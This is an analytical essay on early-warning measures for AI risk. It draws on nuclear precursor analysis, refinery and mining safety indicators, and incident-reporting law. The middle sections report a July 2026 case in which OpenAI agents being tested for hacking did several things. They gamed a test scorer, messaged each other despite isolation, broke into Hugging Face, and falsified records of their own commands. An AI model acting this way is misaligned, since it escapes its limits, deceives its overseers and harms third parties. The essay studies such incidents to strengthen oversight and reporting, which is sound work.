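p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

The rule works for time as well as for runs. Three years contain 1,095 days, so three years without a catastrophe put the upper bound at 3 ÷ 1,095 per day, or one catastrophe a year. If catastrophes happened once a year on average, about one three-year period in 20 would still pass without any. The same record is also consistent with a rate of one in a thousand years, and it isn't enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth. Ruling out every rate above one in a thousand years would require 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

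Even the bound of one a year assumes that next year will resemble the last three, which is a poor assumption for AI. Suppose people used AI agents for 1 million hours in the first year, 2 million in the second and 4 million in the third, with no catastrophes. The bound is then 3 catastrophes per 7 million hours. If use doubles again to 8 million hours, the bound for the fourth year is about 3.4 catastrophes. The models also change, and if only the last six months of the record involve models like today's, the bound for today's models is six a year.

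The runs may not be independent either. A thousand agents that share one model and one test environment will tend to behave well or badly together, so a thousand clean runs could provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined the same attack.

### How nuclear regulators score near misses

Reactor core damage is so rare that nuclear engineers can't learn much by counting cases. In 1978 a review group urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse *precursors*, events that could have led to an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island the following year, an official inquiry concluded that the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces its precursor programme to these two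 recommendations.

In an imaginary example of the method, a plant's core overheats only if the outside power supply fails and both backup generators then fail to start. Each generator fails to start one time in 100. One night a storm cuts the outside power, but both generators start, nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. Once the power was out, the chance of core damage was 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The NRC calls this figure the *conditional core damage probability*. If one generator had been out of service for maintenance that night, the probability would have been 1 in 100, even if the other had started and prevented any harm.

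The NRC also scores faults that had no effect at the time. If a generator would not have started during a three-month period, but nobody needed it, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over those months. This puts the storm, a near miss, on the same scale as the broken generator, a hazard in the engineer's sense. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a fault counts as a precursor at a score of 1 in a million, and an event or fault is "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

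*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year. Plants filed 165 event reports, and a first screening removed 141 of them. Analysis of the other 24, plus one fault for which the plant had filed no report, identified 10 precursors. More dramatic events don't necessarily score higher. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana burned for 41 minutes and shut down the reactor, but its score of 6 in a million was below the threshold for that kind of event at that plant. A generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania that had a faulty part for 96 days did count as a precursor.

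The expected number of severe events is the sum of each near miss's probability of causing one. A hundred near misses at 1% each give one expected severe event, but there is still a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that all hundred end harmlessly. A record with no severe events therefore would not prove that the 1% estimate was too high.

A few events can make up most of the sum. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and Hunter reports that two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A count would give those two the same weight as any other pair. For the same reason, a company that halves its near misses may have barely improved safety if it eliminated only the trivial ones.

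NRC analysts get these probabilities from a computer model of the individual plant, which represents its safety equipment and how one system can back up another. They enter what failed and calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too. They also use precursors to find and correct mistakes in the models. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI agent and its surroundings, and the July case shows how much that matters.

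### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking the hacking test ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw that the agent was supposed to exploit did not allow an attack. Agents that received these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began to work together.

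METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents in this collaboration exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

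Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that would give the right answer to any task. They didn't rely on it because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They attacked another company to get round this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

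Two other METR findings help in judging how dangerous the event was. Of 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false records, because the agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The cases METR noticed were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned fooling the scorer, not people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases.

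Astra, which OpenAI later rated Critical for hacking, was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the breach to "another unreleased OpenAI model". Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and that the rest came mainly from the unreleased model.

The investigation was narrow. The team spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the compromise had spread or how well the company had investigated it. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

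Outsiders have since found more incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks, and had requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

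The three framings had recorded quite different things at each stage.

| | Before the attack | During the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Nothing public. Agents had hijacked a German website in May, but the press linked this to OpenAI only in September | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down | One incident, with some internal datasets and several credentials exposed |
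| Hazard | Inside OpenAI, signs in May that agents were communicating, and an outage in early July after agents compromised an internal service | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own test | METR's findings, and new rules on isolation and monitoring |
| Capability | A published test of hacking skill, ExploitGym, available since 11 May | Whether each agent had submitted the right answer | A new propensity test built from the same problems |

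The contents page of OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the messages in May and the outage in July under activity before the incident. These were the most specific warnings anyone had, but only OpenAI could see them, so a public incident database could not have included them. ExploitGym scores could not have revealed them either, because an agent's score didn't depend on whether it had been talking to other agents.

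The harm row has a weakness too, because it includes only incidents that someone notices. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. A smaller company with weaker monitoring might never have noticed it, and then nobody would have recorded an incident.

### How close it came to something worse

To score the break-in as the NRC would, an assessor first has to choose a severe outcome, such as the agents tampering with a popular model on Hugging Face and harming the people who downloaded it. There is no evidence that they did this. The assessor then needs at least three probabilities: that the agents could have reached the models, that they would have tampered with them, and that nobody would have noticed in time.

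One assessor might choose 1/2, 1/10 and 1/5, which gives 1 in 100. Another might choose 1/10, 1/100 and 1/10, which gives 1 in 10,000. Neither choice is absurd. The NRC's threshold for an "important" precursor is 1 in 10,000, so even the second assessor would put the break-in in a class that American reactors have reached only twice in ten years. But this compares only probabilities, not how severe a corrupted AI model and a damaged reactor core would be.

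The middle number, which describes what the agents would have been willing to do, is the hardest to set because METR's evidence is mixed. The agents knowingly joined an attack on an outside company, which suggests weak restraint. But nearly everything they did served the narrow aim of passing a test, and corrupting public models wouldn't have helped with that. The fairest reading is probably that these agents would have done serious damage if it had seemed useful for their tasks, and otherwise would have had little interest in it. How often serious damage would seem useful depends on future tasks, so it can't be learned by studying this case more closely.

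It is also unclear what limited the harm in the July attack, whereas an analyst of a reactor near miss can name the generator that started. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, but the attack had already faded on July 12, partly because a large share of the agents had stopped at once. METR doesn't know why they stopped. If they reached a routine time limit, the harm was limited partly by luck rather than by a safeguard, and an assessor should not assume that this will happen again.

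Investigators could replace some of this guesswork with measurement by restarting agents from saved points in the July runs, inside a simulation, and giving them an opportunity to do something worse. If 3 of 300 restarted agents tampered with a simulated public model, the assessor would estimate a 1% probability for that step, though, as usual, the agents might have recognised the simulation. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. AI developers would have to preserve their models deliberately to make such tests possible, whereas the reactor in a precursor analysis normally remains available for study.

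Until they do, rough bands reflect the uncertainty better than single figures, and they are precise enough for sorting incidents. An assessor who can't choose between 1% and 1 in 10,000 for the July break-in can still say with confidence that it deserves more attention than an agent that tried a blocked web address once and stopped.

### What California counts

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives four kinds:

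- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results because a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident) has become real
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

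The first three kinds all require actual harm. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the changes lawmakers made to meet objections, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". After that change, the theft of a model's weights would not fall under the first category until someone was hurt, however dangerous the model.

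The July break-in injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the fourth kind. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The official's view is defensible but less clear-cut than it sounds. The agents falsified records of their own actions. The law exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. The law may still not apply, because the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, which may not count as the developer's "controls or monitoring". Someone would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially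 higher risk of catastrophe. The official spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence about the false records.

These definitions determine what will appear in the state's statistics. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps to its view, the first summary will leave out the best-documented near miss of 2026, and a reader might take a zero there for good news. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state has one other source, because large developers must regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but those summaries are also confidential.

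In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can build on. A definition that excludes most near misses works against this purpose, because it delays most of the evidence until people have been hurt. The problem may spread, as the law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

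### Widening the duty to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines largely by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the July break-in through this existing system, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law may not have required it to, since a company can also notify as a precaution. California's rules did not require a report. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, nor do they require developers to routinely share what they have learned with the rest of the industry.

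GovAI makes seven proposals. Two would expand what companies have to report to include near misses and events during training, evaluation and internal use. Three concern investigations: independent investigators for the most serious cases, better ways to trace an agent's actions back to whoever runs it, and rules on which data developers must keep. Under the last two, governments would try out *safe harbours*, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly, and would check that developers fix the failures and pass on the lessons.

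Most of these proposals address a problem that arose in July. OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own agents, and better tracing would have shortened that delay. Investigators worked from transcripts that the agents had partly falsified, and they did not have the main model. Independent investigation happened only because OpenAI allowed it, on terms it had agreed to.

OpenAI wants a narrower change. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned the state against burdensome regulation.

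The word "could" is an important concession because it would bring in near misses, but the proposal protects only third parties. It would cover the July break-in but probably not the messages between agents in May, the outage in early July or the damage to OpenAI's own systems, even though those were the events that could have given a regulator some warning.

The deadline for reporting an incident matters as much as the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June. If OpenAI had discovered this the same day and the law had required a report within 15 days, the report would have been due on 11 July, the day the main attack on Hugging Face began. A report on the May messages would have arrived weeks earlier and might have led someone to ask why isolated agents were exchanging messages.

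### The case against reporting every near miss

The most practical objection is the number of reports. Channel Dive describes an analysis by StackGen, a company that sells software for running IT systems. The analysis covered almost 180,000 public records and attributed 1 in 10 security, privacy and operational incidents to AI. If each record described one incident, about 18,000 incidents would be attributed to AI. If a regulator received that many reports in a year and spent an hour on each, the first reading alone would take ten people a full year. If 15% then needed a detailed analysis, as at the NRC, the regulator would have 2,700 to do, compared with 24 at the NRC in 2024.

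Much of this material would be of little use. The data security company Cyera started from 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents and could verify only 344, fewer than 1 in 20, as relevant to businesses (*Agent-Inflicted Damage*). In 188 of those, an AI system damaged a company's own live systems without any attacker. Cyera sells products to people who worry about such events, so its counts are a better guide to how much material there is than to how serious the danger is.

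The objection is weaker against a law like SB 53, which applies to a small number of developers rather than every business that uses an agent. Thorough investigation would still be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days, and its staff had to hand much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. A hundred such investigations would cost $40 million in computing alone. Regulators would have to choose a few cases, as the NRC does, and their choice would depend on rough estimates of how close each event had come to disaster.

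Vague criteria are a more serious problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but says that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025 and that its own may not be usable in practice. A duty to report anything that "could have" led to serious harm leaves each company's lawyers to decide what qualifies. What gets reported would then depend on how cautious the company is, so one might report every blocked web request while another might have reported nothing in May.

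The NRC avoids much of this by listing events that anyone at a plant can recognise, such as two or more control rods failing to move into the core or a safety system losing its electricity. Analysts judge later how likely an accident was, so nobody has to do so when reporting the event. A list for AI developers might include an agent that reaches a computer outside its permitted environment, uses a password that nobody gave it, falsifies a record of its own actions, or communicates with agents from which it should be isolated. All four happened in July, and the last had already happened in May. A list can't include kinds of event that nobody has imagined, so regulators would also need a voluntary channel for reporting anything that seems odd. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares how nine safety-critical industries have used mandatory thresholds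 and voluntary channels.

Companies also have an incentive to hide near misses. Fear of liability already discourages them from recording harms, and a near miss is easier to conceal because often nobody outside the company has noticed it. After OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, California's attorney general announced an investigation. The outside investigators at METR felt pressure too. They say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

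Safe harbours are the usual answer, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends them, but a company could use an early report to escape responsibility for negligence. A narrower version would stop courts from using the report itself as evidence but leave the company liable for what it did. This wouldn't protect the company's reputation, which may matter more if it is trying to sell its models to hospitals and banks.

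Publishing counts of near misses can discourage developers from detecting them. Suppose one developer has 100 near misses in a year and detects 80% of them, while another has 200 and detects 20%. The first reports 80 and the second reports 40, so the more dangerous company looks twice as safe. The second company also has a reason not to improve its monitoring, because its count would rise. A regulator could remove most of the advantage of poor monitoring by staging near misses at both companies and publishing the share that each one catches. Dividing each company's count by its share gives the true figures, since 80 divided by 0.8 is 100 and 40 divided by 0.2 is 200.

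## Deciding whether a measure gives early warning

A count of near misses can rise before anyone suffers serious harm, but so can plenty of numbers that have nothing to do with the danger. A company that wants to use a measure as a leading indicator should be able to answer yes to five questions:

- Does the measure change before the harm occurs?
- Does evidence, or a causal model that somebody has checked, link it to that harm?
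- Does it change early enough for people to respond?
- Are its false alarms rare enough, or cheap enough, to tolerate?
- Is it hard for the people judged by it to improve the number without improving safety?

The second question sounds too obvious to need asking, yet one of the world's largest oil companies got it wrong for years.

### A refinery with a good safety record

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City when a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid ran into a drum whose stack was open to the air, shot out of the top and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board.

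The refinery's recordable injury rate had been a third of the industry average, and in 2004 it improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people died at the site that year, but the rate excludes deaths. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". In its original investigation, the CSB found that BP executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved.

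Other figures were getting worse. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that spills and other leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen beyond the range of its level gauge, and operators had not reported it. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's business plan listed a likely death within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. The plan also noted that the site was not reporting every incident, "in fear of consequences".

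Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, argues that BP's injury rate was a poor warning of an explosion because it measured a different hazard, not because it was a lagging rather than a leading indicator. Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, trips and vehicles, which have little to do with whether a tower is about to overflow. An airline would not judge the safety of its flights by how often staff miss work through injury. A count of leaks also records past events, but it would have given BP a good warning because leaks and explosions have causes in common.

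An AI company could make the same mistake by tracking only how many wrong answers its chatbot gives. That number could halve while the company's agents gain more unmonitored access to the internet.

### Pairing activities with results

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, recommends measuring each important control in two ways. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) calls this "dual assurance". The leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are doing what the control depends on, such as testing alarms on schedule. The lagging indicator counts the times the control failed, such as when an alarm didn't sound but should have. The failure doesn't have to hurt anyone. Many of HSE's lagging indicators are near misses, which can come well before a serious accident.

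For an isolated test environment, the leading indicator could be the share of network routes that staff inspected this week, and the lagging indicator could be the number of times an agent reached a machine outside. Each helps to interpret the other. If staff inspect every route and agents still get out, staff are looking in the wrong places. If inspections drop to 60% of routes and no agent gets out, the company may have been lucky so far. HSE also tells companies to set a tolerance for each leading indicator in advance and to follow up whenever the figure goes outside it.

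Hopkins admires the guidance but finds its definitions of leading and lagging inconsistent, and thinks the labels matter little. In Hopkins's view, a company should count failures in actual use if they happen often enough to calculate a meaningful rate. If they are too rare, it should count the closest earlier events in the chain of causes that are frequent enough. Hopkins uses the example of Chinese coal mines, where thousands of workers were dying each year at the time. If the mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody should believe that safety had improved.

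Measures of activity are also the easiest to game. A manager who has to train more people can shorten the course in good conscience, but would have to lie to hide equipment failures. Similarly, an AI company can report many hours of red-teaming even if the testers were tired or inexperienced and found little. A better measure would be the share of staged attacks that got past the controls, provided an outsider chose the attacks. Failure counts can also be distorted, as the fear of reporting at Texas City shows.

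After the explosion, the CSB asked the oil industry for a common standard, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) published one in 2010. API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers, from the most lagging to the most leading. The right-hand column below gives possible equivalents for AI agents, which API does not cover.

| Tier | What a refinery counts | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
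|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with greater consequences | An agent breaks into an outside organisation and does serious damage |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | An agent gets out of its environment and does minor damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as going beyond a safe operating limit | A control stops an agent that is trying to get out |
| 4 | How well people run the safety systems, such as completing checks on time | Overdue tests of the monitor, or alerts that nobody answered in time |

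API defines the events in Tiers 1 and 2 precisely enough for companies to publish them and compare results. Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside each site, which can choose indicators that suit its own equipment. Keim (2012), in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, gives the formula for the published rate:

rate = number of events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working for a year, so a refinery with 1,000 workers and three events in a year would have a rate of 0.3. Companies with 91% of US refining capacity reported their 2011 figures to API, so an industry can adopt a shared measure within two years when it has a reason to. AI developers would need to agree on what counts as an escape and publish the number of hours their agents run. Counting hours would be easier for them than for refineries, because computers already log them.

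### Do minor events predict major ones?

Tiered systems are based on the assumption that small failures come before large ones. If minor events become more frequent, a serious one may be imminent, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*. The idea goes back to 1931, when the American safety researcher H. W. Heinrich described a triangle with 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Later researchers never got access to Heinrich's data and have struggled to replicate the ratio.

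Many safety professionals took the triangle to mean that cutting minor accidents would cut severe ones equally. Manuele (2017), a safety consultant, calls this a myth and wants the profession to stop teaching it. Hale, in *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, is milder, calling the belief "only partly true" and saying it misleads people who apply it too widely.

The best statistical evidence comes from American mines, which must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events such as roof falls. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) studied 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. Each near miss at a mine was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal accident there the following year. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) found a 2% increase for 2000 to 2012. The two studies share several researchers and much of their data, so neither fully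 confirms the other.

Both figures are adjusted for hours worked, which makes a large difference. A bigger mine has more near misses and more deaths simply because more people work there. Moore and colleagues found that, without the adjustment, each near miss went with an 8% increase. The results for injuries are less consistent. Moore and colleagues found that permanently disabling injuries predicted deaths even after the adjustment, while Yorio and colleagues did not.

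An increase of 3% per near miss is real but small. If a mine has a 1% chance of a fatal accident next year, ten extra near misses would raise it to about 1.3%. An inspector choosing among 500 mines could use that difference to decide which to visit first, but it would give the manager of a single mine little reason to expect a death soon.

The causes of near misses and deaths don't match well either. In the data used by Moore and colleagues, roof falls made up 73% of near misses but only 9% of deaths, while vehicles and other hauling equipment caused 29% of deaths and under 1% of near misses. Most of these near misses can't have been early versions of the fatal accidents. They may be a sign of a badly run mine, where several kinds of accident are more likely. Yorio and colleagues found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal accident. Those mines may have become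 more dangerous, or the death may have made people report things they used to ignore, so a rising count could be either bad or good news.

The critics are right about the general claim, but the refinery example supports a narrower one, that minor events are useful warnings when they share a causal path with the major event, as leaks do with explosions. A lawyer's brief full of invented citations is almost no evidence that an AI agent will escape from its test environment. Messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated are much better evidence, because the isolation has already failed.

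### How much time an indicator must leave

A warning that is accurate but late is of little use. In an invented example, a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and the best model is at a quarter of the level that would be dangerous. Two more doublings would take it there, which leaves eight months. If the company needs 12 months to build safeguards, it has already missed its chance. It should have set the alarm three doublings below the dangerous level, at an eighth. In general,

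alarm level = dangerous level × 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time)

The response time has to run from when the ability passes the alarm level until the safeguards work. If the company tests only every four months, the ability could pass that level the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. To be safe, the alarm level would have to be one doubling lower, at a sixteenth.

Setting an alarm at a lower level means it will go off for more models that never become dangerous. Shortening the response time is often better. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that, before the final training run begins, developers model the risks, set thresholds and predict which safeguards they will need. If such preparation cut the company's response time from 12 months to eight, and the company tested continuously, an alarm at a quarter of the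 dangerous level would be just early enough.

The doubling time in the formula is a forecast, and trends in AI have changed speed before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared four measures of ability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

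A 40% acceleration would shorten the four-month doubling time in the example to about 2.9 months. An alarm at one eighth of the dangerous level would then give less than nine months of warning instead of 12. To keep 12 months, the company would need an alarm at about one eighteenth of that level. This may be too pessimistic for some risks, because the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on them. Skill at laboratory work might not have sped up as much.

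Smooth curves also hide how abilities increase in steps, with each new model. On OpenAI's newer set of browser flaws, for example, the score jumped from 11.5% for Sol to 39.0% for Astra. If the alarm had been set at 20% and the danger level at 35%, Astra would have passed both at once. Developers can reduce this problem by testing partly trained versions of a model to get several readings between releases.

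### How well people foresaw AI progress

Setting a warning threshold for a future capability requires knowing roughly how fast that capability will grow, and such forecasts have a poor record. The progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored a further 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events in general, and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more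 bullish than most, predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Forecasts look more accurate in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was about right for two tests and fairly close for two more. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This is worrying because Cybench is one of the tests that risk modellers use to estimate the danger of cyberattacks.

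Forecasts for a single year are probably easier than longer ones, and people who answer a survey about AI tests may know more than the public. Neither revenue nor mathematics is a dangerous ability, so a safety team can't use Todd's results to work out exactly how much margin to add. But the results do show the direction of the errors, and a company that had planned its safeguards around the superforecasters' expectations would have been late. It is safer to set alarms using the fastest forecast a well-informed person could defend than the median, because preparing a few months early is usually less harmful than preparing a few months late.

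### What an alarm proves

An alarm can be quite accurate and still be wrong most of the time. Take 1,000 models, of which 50, or 5%, have a dangerous ability. The alarm goes off for 80% of the dangerous models, which is 40, and for 20% of the 950 harmless ones, which is 190. Only 40 of the 230 alarms are genuine:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

If the alarm goes off, the probability of danger rises from 5% to about 17%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 1.3%. Both changes are useful, but neither is conclusive.

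Whether people should tolerate nearly five false alarms for every genuine one depends on what they do when an alarm goes off. If each alarm leads to two weeks of further testing, the delay is reasonable for avoiding a disaster. If each one means abandoning a model that cost a billion dollars to train, the company will soon find reasons to stop using the test. An alarm from an inexpensive first test should therefore trigger a better test and some temporary precautions. If a second test has the same accuracy and makes its mistakes independently, alarms from both raise the probability that the danger is real to about 46%. A second test that tends to make the same mistakes as the first would add much less.

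When a danger is rare, reducing false alarms improves an alarm's credibility more than catching more real cases does. If an alarm caught all 50 dangerous models but also went off for 190 harmless ones, only 21% of its warnings would be correct. If another alarm caught 40 dangerous models and went off for 5% of the harmless ones, 46% of its warnings would be correct. But it would miss ten dangerous models, which might be unacceptable if any one of them could kill thousands of people.

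### Four risks compared

How much warning each framing gives depends on the risk. The lead times below are rough judgements.

| Risk | What would move first | How far ahead | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by a deployed system | Differences between groups in a trial on past cases (hazard) | Weeks before launch | Strong, since auditors can check real decisions |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Scores on hacking tests (capability) | Weeks to months | Moderate, since attacks are common but AI's part in them is hard to establish |
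| AI-assisted biological weapons | Scores on tests of laboratory knowledge (capability) | Possibly years, but very uncertain | Weak, with no known attack to compare against |
| Loss of human control | Near misses and misbehaviour in tests (hazard and propensity) | About two months in the July 2026 case; unknown for anything worse | Weak, with one well-documented case |

Discrimination is the easiest of the four to catch early. A company that wants to screen job applicants with a model can first run it on old applications and compare the results for different groups. To reliably tell a pass rate of 30% from one of 20%, it needs about 290 applicants from each group. If the company skips the trial and receives 100 applications a day, half from each group, it will have the same evidence six days after launch, but by then about 29 people will have lost a chance they should have had.

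Those 29 rejections are harm, but counting them quickly would protect later applicants. Hopkins would measure this harm directly, because it happens often enough to form a rate. Public incident lists miss most such rejections, so the company or an auditor has to count them. Capability tests add almost nothing, since a simple model can discriminate as badly as an advanced one. The main weakness is that a company can choose from hundreds of fairness measures whichever makes its model look best, unless a regulator names the measure first.

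With cyberattacks, capability usually increases before harm does, because attackers can't use a skill that no model has. But the public may not get much notice. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. An organisation that takes 60 days to repair its exposed software could not have finished before the release. Limits on who could use Astra's hacking abilities gave such organisations longer, so the lead time depended on those limits as well as on a test score.

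Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to check a causal model against events. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task an AI model would have to solve to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Once an AI model solves that task, researchers can see whether such attacks increase. They will have trouble separating the effect of AI from other changes, such as a new type of ransomware or a war, but a badly wrong prediction would at least show that the causal model needs revising.

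Tests of biological knowledge might give the longest warning, because somebody with a capable model still has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. But these tests have already given their warning, since OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and a higher score would add little. Useful warning now has to come from measures of the controls, such as how often testers get past the filters that block dangerous requests.

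The effectiveness of safeguards can change much faster than a model's ability. If somebody publishes a new way around the filters, a control that worked one day may fail the next, and the years of warning that ability tests seemed to provide will not help. Counting harms would give no warning, because the first harm recorded could be an epidemic.

### A warning scale for loss of control

For the fourth risk, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method called "indications and warning" from intelligence agencies. The institute, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system goes so far beyond its authorised limits that its operators can't prevent, contain or reverse the results. It names seven behaviours that could be signs of this: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission,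 pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. It calls each behaviour an *indicator* and a documented case of one an *indication*.

At Level 0, nobody has observed any of these behaviours. There are five warning levels above that:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
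| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large-scale |

Engineers and officials can use the scale as a shared vocabulary and as a guide to what to look for before a disaster. It is less helpful for deciding how serious a particular event is, as the July break-in at Hugging Face shows. OpenAI's agents deceived a scorer, gained unauthorized access, falsified records and did some damage to another company, which points to Level 4. But they did this during an internal evaluation, which points to Level 1. Two careful analysts could rate the event three levels apart because the scale treats an evaluation as a contained setting, and this one was not contained.

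The levels also don't account for exposure. If an agent seriously misbehaves in one of every 10 million tasks, a company that runs a million tasks a year should expect one case every ten years, while a company that runs 100 million should expect ten a year. The second company could reach Level 3 with an agent no worse than the first's, so the scale needs a rate alongside each level.

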